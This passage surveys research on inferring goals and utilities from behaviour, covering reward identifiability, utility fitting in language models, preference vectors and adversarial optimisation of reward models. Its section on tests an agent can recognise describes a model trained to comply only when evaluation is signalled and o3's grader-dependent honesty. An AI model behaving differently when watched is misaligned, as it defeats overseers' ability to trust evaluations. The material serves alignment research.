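Under the shaped rewards, the best policy is still to move right at every step. From A, staying forever earns −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, while walking straight to C earns −7.7 + 0.9 × 4 = −4.1. From B, staying forever earns 3 and moving on earns 4. Moving right therefore beats staying forever by 0.9 from A and by 1 from B, the same margins as before the shaping. Someone who read the shaped rewards as likes and dislikes would wrongly conclude that the agent hates leaving A and enjoys staying at B.

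The potential of a state that ends the run has to be 0, because the agent never leaves that state and so no later step cancels out the potential. If Φ(C) were −2, moving from B to C would give a reward of 1 − 1.8 + 3 = 2.2. Staying at B forever would give 3, so the agent would stay.

### Rewriting a reward function in a readable form

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use potential shaping to make reward functions easier to read:

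1. Take any reward function that a computer can evaluate, however someone obtained it.
2. Choose a cost that is low for readable functions. One option is the average size of the rewards, which favours functions that are close to zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change in reward from one step to the next.
3. Adjust the potentials, by small steps that reduce the cost, until it stops falling.
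4. Plot the resulting rewards for a person to inspect.

Minimising the average size turns the shaped corridor into a table with −0.09 for staying at A, −0.1 for staying at B and 0 for both moves. This table is much easier to read, because only waiting is penalised. But it isn't the original table, and it contains no reward for reaching C. "Wants to reach C" and "dislikes waiting" describe the same preferences over policies.

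Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square. They disguised the reward with potentials based on distance from the goal, and then with random ones. In both cases, the method recovered a reward close to the original.

Rewards learned from artificial demonstrations or preference comparisons were harder to simplify. In the grids, they still looked noisy after rewriting. In mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, rewriting made them simpler but left some noise. Jenner and Gleave think this noise probably reflects errors in the learned rewards, since potential shaping can't remove it. The method can therefore help to find faults even when the rewritten reward is still noisy.

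Few researchers work on explaining reward functions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, and has no category for explaining the reward.

### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what different kinds of data would leave undetermined about the function, even if an observer had unlimited data. In the table, a "noisy" agent or judge makes random errors, and fewer of them when the difference in value is larger.

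| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions best in each state |
| Policy of a noisy agent | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
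| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | The same, and the scale of the rewards |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of runs | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any fragments of runs | The scale, rewards for impossible steps and, in some environments, more |

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the gap for noisy agents by counting. The corridor has four possible steps, so there are four unknown rewards. A noisy agent's policy gives two probabilities, one for moving from A and one for moving from B. This leaves two free numbers, which correspond to the potentials of A and B.

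Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the error rate shows how much better one option is than the other. Under the original corridor rewards, the direct run from B is worth 1 and the direct run from A is worth 0.9. Someone whose errors follow the logistic rule used for reward models would prefer the run from B 52% of the time. Under the shaped rewards, the runs are worth 4 and −4.1, and the same person would prefer the run from B more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who made no errors would always prefer the run from B under either set of rewards, so their choices wouldn't show the change in the size of the difference. But noisy comparisons have this advantage only if people's errors follow the assumed rule exactly, which is unlikely.

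The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. A designer who wants only the best policy for the same environment can use any utility function that fits the behaviour, provided all the functions that fit lead to the same actions. But even error-free comparisons may not be enough to identify that policy. They may show that a person prefers a cure to no change and no change to death, without showing what risk of death the person would accept for a cure.

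The ambiguity matters more when the environment changes. The corridor has no direct step from A to C, so a learned function can assign −1,000 to such a step and still fit all the data. Suppose a new, slippery floor makes 1% of moves from A slide straight to C. Under the learned function, moving from A is then worth about −9 and staying is worth 0, so an agent that maximises it will never leave A. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to. If the data don't determine how an action's reward is divided among its possible results, the learned function can give that action any average reward in a new environment where those results have different probabilities.

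### Separating goals from mistakes

The methods described so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. But people make systematic mistakes, and an observer who doesn't know which actions are mistakes has to infer the goal and the mistakes together.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skills and biases. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy is enough to prove this.

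The same problem arises with a less contrived planner. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Applying −p to −R then gives the same policy as applying p to R, because the two minus signs cancel. In the corridor, a rational agent that gains 1 at C moves right, and so does an anti-rational agent that loses 1 at C and always picks the action with the lowest expected total reward. The two agents would also behave identically in every other environment, so further experiments can't distinguish them.

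This ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to predict a machine, since both descriptions predict the same actions. It matters when a machine infers a person's goals in order to help them, because the wrong description would lead it to pursue the opposite of what the person wants. It would also matter if someone corrected the agent's planning, since an anti-rational agent that became rational would start avoiding C.

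Choosing the simplest planner and reward function that fit the behaviour gives little reason to reject the anti-rational pair, even though that pair seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. The anti-rational pair differs from the rational one by two minus signs, which add very little to the program, so the two pairs are about equally simple.

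Absurd pairs also do well on this measure. One combines a reward of 0 everywhere with a planner that always returns the observed policy. Another combines a reward for whatever the agent does, as in Shah's construction, with a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. A program for either pair is little longer than a program for the policy. The true pair can't be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function also produces the policy.

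The true pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd pairs are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the true pair is more complex.

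People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. A machine would need similar assumptions. If one of them were wrong, the machine could fit every observation of a person's behaviour and still infer the opposite of that person's goal.

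### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows the agent's goal but not its world model. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

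One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to make as many patients well as possible. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. Only two types have blood pressure that counts as "improved". Treatment 1 makes both of these types well, and treatment 0 makes only one of them well. The question is which treatment the AI will choose for patients on a second drug that gives everyone improved blood pressure.

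Among the two types already observed at that level, treatment 1 helps an extra fifth of all patients compared with treatment 0. The other three types make up three-fifths of patients, and the data don't show how they would respond. If the AI believes only treatment 1 would help them, treatment 1 leads by 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If it believes only treatment 0 would help them, treatment 0 leads by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

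The range widens if the AI pursues a proxy for health. Suppose the AI's measure counts at least 90% of the patients who are well by the intended measure as well. Treatment 0 could then lead by as much as 0.64, and treatment 1 by as much as 0.82. If nothing is known about how the two measures are related, the data don't rule out any difference between the treatments. The same is true if the AI learns that something has changed but the observer doesn't know how the AI interprets the change.

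These limits apply to what an observer can guarantee across every world model that fits the data. Many of those models may be implausible, and a prediction based on a plausible one can still be right. But a safety case requires knowing that the agent won't choose the dangerous action, and its behaviour in the old environment may not show this.

### Tests that an agent can recognise

An agent that can tell when someone is testing it adds another difficulty. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that behavioural tests can't single out such an agent's goal under three assumptions:

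- The tests cover a finite set of situations.
- The agent's behaviour may depend on signs that it is being tested.
- At least two possible goals lead to the same behaviour in every test and to different behaviour elsewhere.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption. The practical question is how easily such agents can arise. In one of Santos-Grueiro's illustrations, an agent has to cross a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the layouts in actual use do. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and otherwise risks a shortcut, so the two behave identically in testing.

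Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce this behaviour, but not that models develop it without being trained to. The o3 model, whose honesty came to depend on its beliefs about graders, is closer to an example of that.

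How much an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and real use depends on how much it can learn about which one it is in. If the two are equally likely and the agent's observations carry I bits of information about which one it is in, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I). With 0.005 bits, the limit is 10 percentage points. With half a bit or more, the formula no longer restricts the difference at all. Making tests resemble real use therefore helps, but the resemblance has to cover everything the agent observes.

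### Assumptions that restore an answer

If the agent acts optimally, watching it in several environments removes much of the ambiguity. Suppose the experimenter opens a zero-reward exit next to A. An agent that dislikes the corridor will take the exit, while one that wants the prize will still walk to C. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions change the state needs only a small number of environments to recover the reward, up to scale and an added constant. However, the experimenter can never rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

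That result assumes a reward that depends only on the state. The shaped corridor breaks this assumption, since entering B from A gives a reward of −7.7 and staying at B gives 0.3, although both steps end in B. If rewards may depend on both the old state and the new one, changing the environment can't reveal potential shaping, because shaping preserves the best policy whatever effects the actions have.

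Changing the discount can reveal which rewards the agent has. If the corridor agent's discount fell to 0.5, it would still walk to C under the original rewards. Under the shaped rewards, walking to C would earn −7.7 + 0.5 × 4 = −5.7 and staying at A forever would earn −1, so the agent would stay. Cao and colleagues prove that for a noisy agent, observing its policy under two discounts, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that rewards depend on the state and the action, and stay fixed when the environment changes. An experimenter can rarely change an agent's discount, so using different environments is usually more practical.

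An observer can also restrict the reward function in advance. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that are sparse, meaning mostly zero, among other restrictions. In the corridor, assuming sparsity lets the observer pick out the original table, because it is the only version under potential shaping with a single non-zero reward. But an agent's real goal need not be sparse, and the observer can't tell from the data whether it is.

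Knowing an agent's biases helps an observer separate its goals from its mistakes. Suppose someone sets an alarm every evening to go running and switches it off every morning. An observer who assumes that all errors are random will conclude that the person prefers to sleep, because random errors wouldn't recur every day. An observer who allows for a bias towards immediate comfort can explain both the alarm and the lie-in, and can infer that the person wants to run. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that infers such biases together with preferences. The observer still has to decide that the bias is a mistake and not part of what the person wants.

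Interventions can fill gaps that passive observation leaves. In the medical example, researchers could give some patients the second drug in the original environment and record how they respond to each treatment. If the AI also learned those results, its beliefs about such patients would be settled. Bellot and colleagues prove that bounds from several such environments are tighter than those from one. An experimenter can also change what the agent believes, as researchers did with o3 using invented documents about graders, or edit its internal state, as in the maze network. Santos-Grueiro suggests using internal evidence when an agent can recognise tests, but notes that researchers still can't reliably tell whether an internal feature reflects a lasting goal or a habit specific to the test.

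## Measuring a language model's utilities from its choices

To study a language model's preferences, an observer can describe two outcomes, ask which one the model prefers, and repeat this for thousands of pairs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to the answers of 23 models and got the best fits for the largest ones. A good fit doesn't show whether the function guides the model's behaviour or only summarises its answers to one kind of question. Researchers have since tested whether such a function extends to new options, whether preferred outcomes make a model work better, and whether the function corresponds to anything inside the network.

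### Fitting numbers to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Put two outcomes in a prompt, labelled A and B, and ask which implied state of the world the model would prefer. The model must answer only "A" or "B".
2. Ask ten times, then swap the two outcomes and ask ten more times.
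3. Pool the answers into the share that chose each outcome.
4. Fit a mean utility and a variance to every outcome, so that the formula below reproduces these shares as closely as possible.
5. Pick new pairs whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons, then ask again and refit.

The last step saves a great deal of work, since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs.

The formula comes from a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model an outcome's utility varies from one comparison to the next. Each time, it comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the outcome's own mean μ and variance σ², and the outcome with the higher utility wins. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

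P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The denominator is then √1 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose x 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, the denominator would be 2 and the model would choose x only 69% of the time, although the means are the same.

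Any set of answers has a best-fitting function of this kind, so the fit is informative only if the function predicts answers that the researchers held back. These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also checked random triples of outcomes for cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, which break the transitivity axiom. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%.

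The result was similar for lotteries. In larger models, the fitted utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing was closer to the average of the utility of $100 and the utility of nothing. This was also true when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, such as each candidate's chance of winning an election.

Some outcomes seem to score well because of what they lead to. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting states that led to a good or bad ending with different probabilities. Larger models had utilities that more closely matched a value function for some reward on the endings. The match was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. A high fitted utility therefore doesn't show that the model ranks an outcome highly for its own sake.

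### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed numbers in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates, which compare how much a model values different groups of people. To find them, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, in each outcome and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

On such a curve, every doubling adds the same utility, whether from 10 lives to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The exchange rate between two groups comes from finding the numbers at which their utilities are equal:

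a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂

If both curves have the same slope a, this gives N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). Suppose the slope is 0.5 and the curve for Japanese lives is 1.15 higher than the curve for American lives. The ratio is then e^2.3, or about 10, so about ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life. If the slopes differ, the ratio depends on the number of lives. If the slope for Japanese lives were 0.4 instead, the ratio would be about 10 to 1 for one Japanese life but only about 2.5 to 1 for a thousand.

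In the utilities fitted to the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist life was worth roughly ten Christian lives. The model's own wellbeing had a higher utility than a middle-class American's.

Developers could easily miss such weights, because nobody wrote them down and they appear only when someone combines many comparisons. A single choice to save people in Japan is unremarkable. Asking the model isn't reliable either, because, as Mazeika and colleagues note, the reply may be a denial that it values one country's people over another's. If the rates are real, they show that a goal can be unrecognisable because it gives familiar things unfamiliar weights. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining text is partly responsible, because different companies' models have more similar utilities as they get larger. They treat the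 findings as a reason to rewrite models' utilities directly.

But an extreme exchange rate doesn't require a strong preference. In the invented example, if every outcome has a variance of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 means that the model chooses the Japanese lives 87% of the time when the numbers are equal. If the slope were 2 instead of 0.5, the same 87% would give an exchange rate of only 1.8. The rate can therefore be large because the model's answers hardly depend on the number of lives. A person who read the country names and ignored the numbers would also get an enormous rate. Interpreting the rate therefore requires knowing the slope, and offering the model a choice between, say, five American lives and one Japanese life would test the trade directly.

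### What the wording and the order contribute

Forcing the model to choose may create some of the pattern. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison between countries with a neutral option added, and GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair. Without that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

The result could mean either that GPT-4o is indifferent and slight accidental leanings decide its answer when it has to pick one, or that it has learned to profess neutrality about nationality while the leanings remain. In either case, the exchange rate may predict what the model does in software that ranks patients and allows no ties, but it is poor evidence of what the model does when it can decline to choose. Forcing a choice also hides Thornley's distinction between indifference and having no preference at all.

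The question also leaves out information. When one option is that ten people recover from a terminal illness, the model isn't told what happens to the people in the other option. Asking about the "implied" state of the world can also lead the model to infer more than the text contains. A thousand recoveries in a poor country might imply that its hospitals have improved, which would be worth more than the thousand lives. A tester can reduce the ambiguity by describing who lives and who dies in each option, and can then check whether the exchange rate changes.

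The order of the options also matters. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It always chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". Averaging over both orders gives each option a 50% share in such cases, and across many models this made the fitted utilities better at predicting new answers.

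That explanation is convincing for GPT-4o, whose answers changed when the stakes did. It wouldn't apply to a model that always picked the first option regardless of the stakes. Averaging would give each outcome in every pair a 50% share, so all the fitted means would be equal and they couldn't be used to estimate trade-offs. A tester should report how often swapping the options changes which outcome the model picks, because the averaged utilities don't show this.

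Researchers disagree about how much superficial changes to the questions matter. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software logs. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these versions. Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey and found that reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. Both results can hold because utilities for a list that includes a kayak and an asteroid strike will stay highly correlated as long as the extremes stay in place, even if options with similar utilities change places. Exchange rates between countries depend on those similar options, so a high overall correlation doesn't show that the rates are stable.

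### One ordering or several

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ordering, but averaging over several consistent orderings can also produce cycles. Suppose a language model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Political theorists call this Condorcet's voting paradox.

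Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models for inconsistent preferences. The models compared jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might hit. In the car dilemmas, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The inconsistencies remained significant when the researchers held the wording and presentation order fixed, and a mixture of several preference orderings often predicted new answers better than a single one.

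Their statistical test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A is usually chosen over B, and B over C, then A must be chosen over C at least as often as A is over B and at least as often as B is over C. This has to hold if every item's utility is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each outcome its own variance, so choices that fit the formula can violate the condition without forming a cycle, and failing the test doesn't by itself rule the formula out. The cycle with the athlete does rule it out, unless the cycle is a sampling accident. Under the formula, the outcome with the higher mean utility should be chosen more than half the time, so a cycle would require A's mean to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

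On the car dilemmas, the estimated number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The estimate of 4.9 is uncertain because the method became less reliable with five orderings in trials on artificial data. One model's estimate was also nearly five when it compared the populations of cities, a question with a correct answer, so some orderings may be different rules of thumb rather than sets of values. If a model does have several orderings, its averaged utilities may not describe any answer that a user receives, because each answer comes from only one ordering.

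### Extending the function to graded options

A fitted function gives a number to each outcome on the researchers' list and to nothing else. A goal should also apply to outcomes that nobody has listed. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making outcomes gradually better or worse:

1. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each. A ladder about a recession, for example, could run from a very deep one to a very mild one.
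2. They had a second model check that the seven versions were in a clear order, and kept 100 of 146 ladders.
3. They compared all seven versions with each of 30 fixed outcomes, asking ten times in each order.
4. For each ladder and fixed outcome, they plotted how often the model chose the ladder's version as it improved. This gave 3,000 curves for each model.

If a model chooses a moderate recession over some other outcome, it should be at least as likely to choose a mild recession over that outcome. The curve should therefore be monotone, meaning that it never falls. The table gives the share of monotone curves for the three GPT-5.4 models and three others.

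| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering helped more than making them larger. Nano with reasoning did better than the full-sized model without it, and Mini did best in both columns. This counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. However, companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so size isn't the only difference between them. Reasoning doesn't always help, since GLM-4.5 Hybrid did worse with it.

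When Ajayi and colleagues asked models to choose between two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But a model could prefer the fifth version to the fourth and still choose the fourth more often when each was compared with the same fixed outcome. A version's position on the ladder also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. The models' answers mostly reflected improvements between versions, but not reliably when the improvements were small.

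The test can be too strict, because a curve fails if it dips even slightly at one step. If a model were indifferent at two neighbouring steps and gave 20 random answers at each, it would choose the better version fewer times in about 44% of cases. Ajayi and colleagues turned off random sampling, which reduces this problem, but some neighbouring versions may still be too similar for a model to tell apart.

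It can also be too lenient. If the model always chooses the fixed outcome, the ladder's share is 0 at every step and the curve counts as monotone. This affects the top score in the table, which belongs to Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Only 58.0% of that model's curves had a statistically detectable upward trend, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one. Such curves are consistent, but they provide little evidence that the model's preferences respond to improvements.

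Ajayi and colleagues found the largest number of monotone curves for outcomes about life and species, and the smallest number for outcomes about personal freedom and religion. They suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That may be right, but the evidence is thin, since the final set had four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

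A fitted utility function may reliably predict that a model will choose a cure for a disease over a kayak, but be unreliable for estimating an exchange rate that depends on small differences in utility. A perfect score on the ladders would show that the model's answers fit together across new options, but not that the model acts on those answers when nobody asks it to choose.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

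People usually work harder for results they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do the same in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models over four kinds of outcome: lives saved by religion, lives saved by country, animals saved by species, and political policies. The fitted functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, so the models' stated preferences were consistent by the usual standard.

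The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

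Preferred outcomes did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks. Across all the tasks, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A direct instruction to make an effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and entries written with that instruction won 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore write better, and the judges could recognise better work.

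Zhou and Ackerman rule out several other explanations. The models weren't already doing their best for both kinds of outcome, because the effort instruction had produced better entries than the ordinary prompt, while the entries for preferred outcomes were no better than the ordinary ones. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

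One result shows that the models didn't simply ignore the stated consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes without using the models' rankings, and developers had probably trained models to avoid such causes. A learned reluctance to help with harm would explain the result without any general drive towards high-utility outcomes.

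The experiment is strong evidence that these utilities don't act as incentives for effort in writing tasks, but weaker evidence that they have no influence on behaviour. Someone who prefers one charity to another may still translate a letter equally well for both, and developers train models to do good work for whoever asks. A preference could have more effect when the task involves a decision. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

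*Value Leakage* (2026), however, reports that how persistently models work on a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the donation. Persistence may be a more sensitive measure than the quality of a short text, since a model working on a long task has many chances to stop. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models of the time.

A model's answers to direct questions may predict its decisions poorly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to such answers with choices in the final rounds of games. In a final round there are no later moves to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would obtain for itself. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model. A developer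 who wants to know how a model will trade its own gain against someone else's should therefore observe it making that trade as well as ask about it.

### A preference vector inside the model

If a utility function guides a model's choices, the utilities it assigns may appear in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while it reads a prompt. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, searched for these utilities in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model pairs of tasks and let it choose which one to complete. The model has to start on the task it chooses, so this is closer to real behaviour than stating a preference between distant events, but the utilities cover tasks rather than states of the world.

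The researchers fitted a utility to each task and trained a linear probe to predict it:

predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at the end of the task's text, b is a constant, and w gives each activation a weight. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector. On tasks they left out of training, the predicted utilities had a correlation of about 0.87 with the fitted utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left out a whole topic, the correlations for that topic were about 0.83 and 0.87.

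A probe could achieve this by recognising what a task is about, without detecting how the model values it. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a comparison probe on a separate network that only encodes the content of text, and its predictions were less accurate. They also changed the model's persona, the character it plays. The default persona is a helpful assistant, but a prompt can give the model a different one, such as an evil character.

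In Gemma, the preference vector scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below similar harmless ones under the assistant persona, but 1.15 points above them under the evil persona. The comparison probe scored harmful tasks lower under both personas. The vector therefore follows something that changes with the persona even when the tasks stay the same.

To test whether the model uses this information to choose, the researchers added the vector to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest setting, equal to 6% of the activations' average size, Gemma chose the task that received the added vector about 99% of the time. Reversing the direction reduced this to about 1%, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Jiang and colleagues' axis had no such effect on choices.

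Steering with the same vector also changed choices under other personas. Across six of them, it moved the average chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that merely repeated the assistant's preferences would have predicted them badly. When the assistant's vector was applied to activations under the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of 0.243 with that persona's utilities. This suggests that the personas share some of the mechanism for ranking tasks, but the predictions account for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities.

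The steering results come only from Gemma. In Qwen, the vector predicted choices even more accurately than in Gemma, but adding it had no comparable effect on them. A version of Qwen further trained to be sadistic shared essentially no preference information with the default assistant, in either direction. The shared mechanism may be specific to smaller models, or to personas created by prompts rather than training.

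"Preference vector" may also be too narrow a name. In both models, the vector gave clearly different scores to true and false statements, although the researchers had trained it only on choices between tasks. It may track a broader kind of approval, covering correct statements as well as attractive tasks. Gilg and colleagues don't claim that it is the only such direction, since others predicted choices equally well within the original set of tasks. Changing activations along this direction can control Gemma's choices, but this doesn't show that the model normally chooses by comparing two values along it.

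A high score means roughly "favoured by the current persona", so a safety monitor that treats high scores as a sign of harmless intentions would be wrong about a model playing an evil character. Even adding a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt changed which tasks the models chose, and the vector's predictions correlated with those changes at about 0.95. Anyone who publishes a model's utilities should therefore include the full prompt that produced them, and repeat the measurement under the prompts the model will receive in use.

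## Finding what a learned reward function scores highest

A utility function that ranks almost every outcome correctly can still be dangerous, because an agent that maximises it pursues the highest-scoring outcome, even if that score is wrong. Suppose a language model writes a certain kind of faulty answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores that answer above every good one. A test on 500 randomly drawn answers has about a 5% chance of including a faulty one. Software that draws 60,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep a faulty answer more than 99% of the time. In the loop that Marklund and colleagues analysed, the faulty reward function was correct for every state except one, and the best policy under it stayed in that state.

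Developers usually test reward models on pairs of ordinary answers, which shows little about the outcomes that would score highest. Testers also have to search for those outcomes, as an optimiser would, and then judge them by some standard other than the score.

### Images that only a network recognises

Image classifiers gave an early example of how strange these outcomes can be. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random images and made small random changes to them. Whenever a change raised the classifier's confidence that an image belonged to some class, they kept the new image and changed it further.

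In fewer than 50 rounds, a search found images that looked nothing like digits but that a network trained on handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence. A second network, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool when the search changed individual pixels. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. When the search used a program that draws regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. People had used the same kind of program to breed images that both they and the network could identify, so the patterns themselves didn't prevent recognition.

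Once someone knows the label, they can often see what raised the score. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, but no starfish. The network was trained to tell starfish from 999 other classes, and a few distinctive features were enough. Repeating a feature often raised the network's confidence slightly, so many images repeat the same element.

Some of these images also fooled a second network with a different design. For the digits, Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data under a separate label. The retrained network learned to reject them, but the search found new ones, even after many rounds of this.

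These networks are long out of date, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a recognisable image could have scored as highly. But nothing in a search guided only by the score makes it end at a recognisable image.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A search over text can be exhaustive if the answers are short enough, because a language model has a finite vocabulary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the models were built on Google's Gemma, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and the others on Meta's Llama, which has about 128,000.

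The table compares two models that one developer trained on the same preference data.

| | Built on Gemma | Built on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Love, wonder, hope, joy | Freedom, love, life, opportunity |
| Lowest scores | Words for violence, slurs, some identity groups | Fragments of program code, some identity groups |

Most of the top answers are ones a person might give. An exception is "sonder", which scored nearly as highly as "love" in the Gemma-based model. The word was coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

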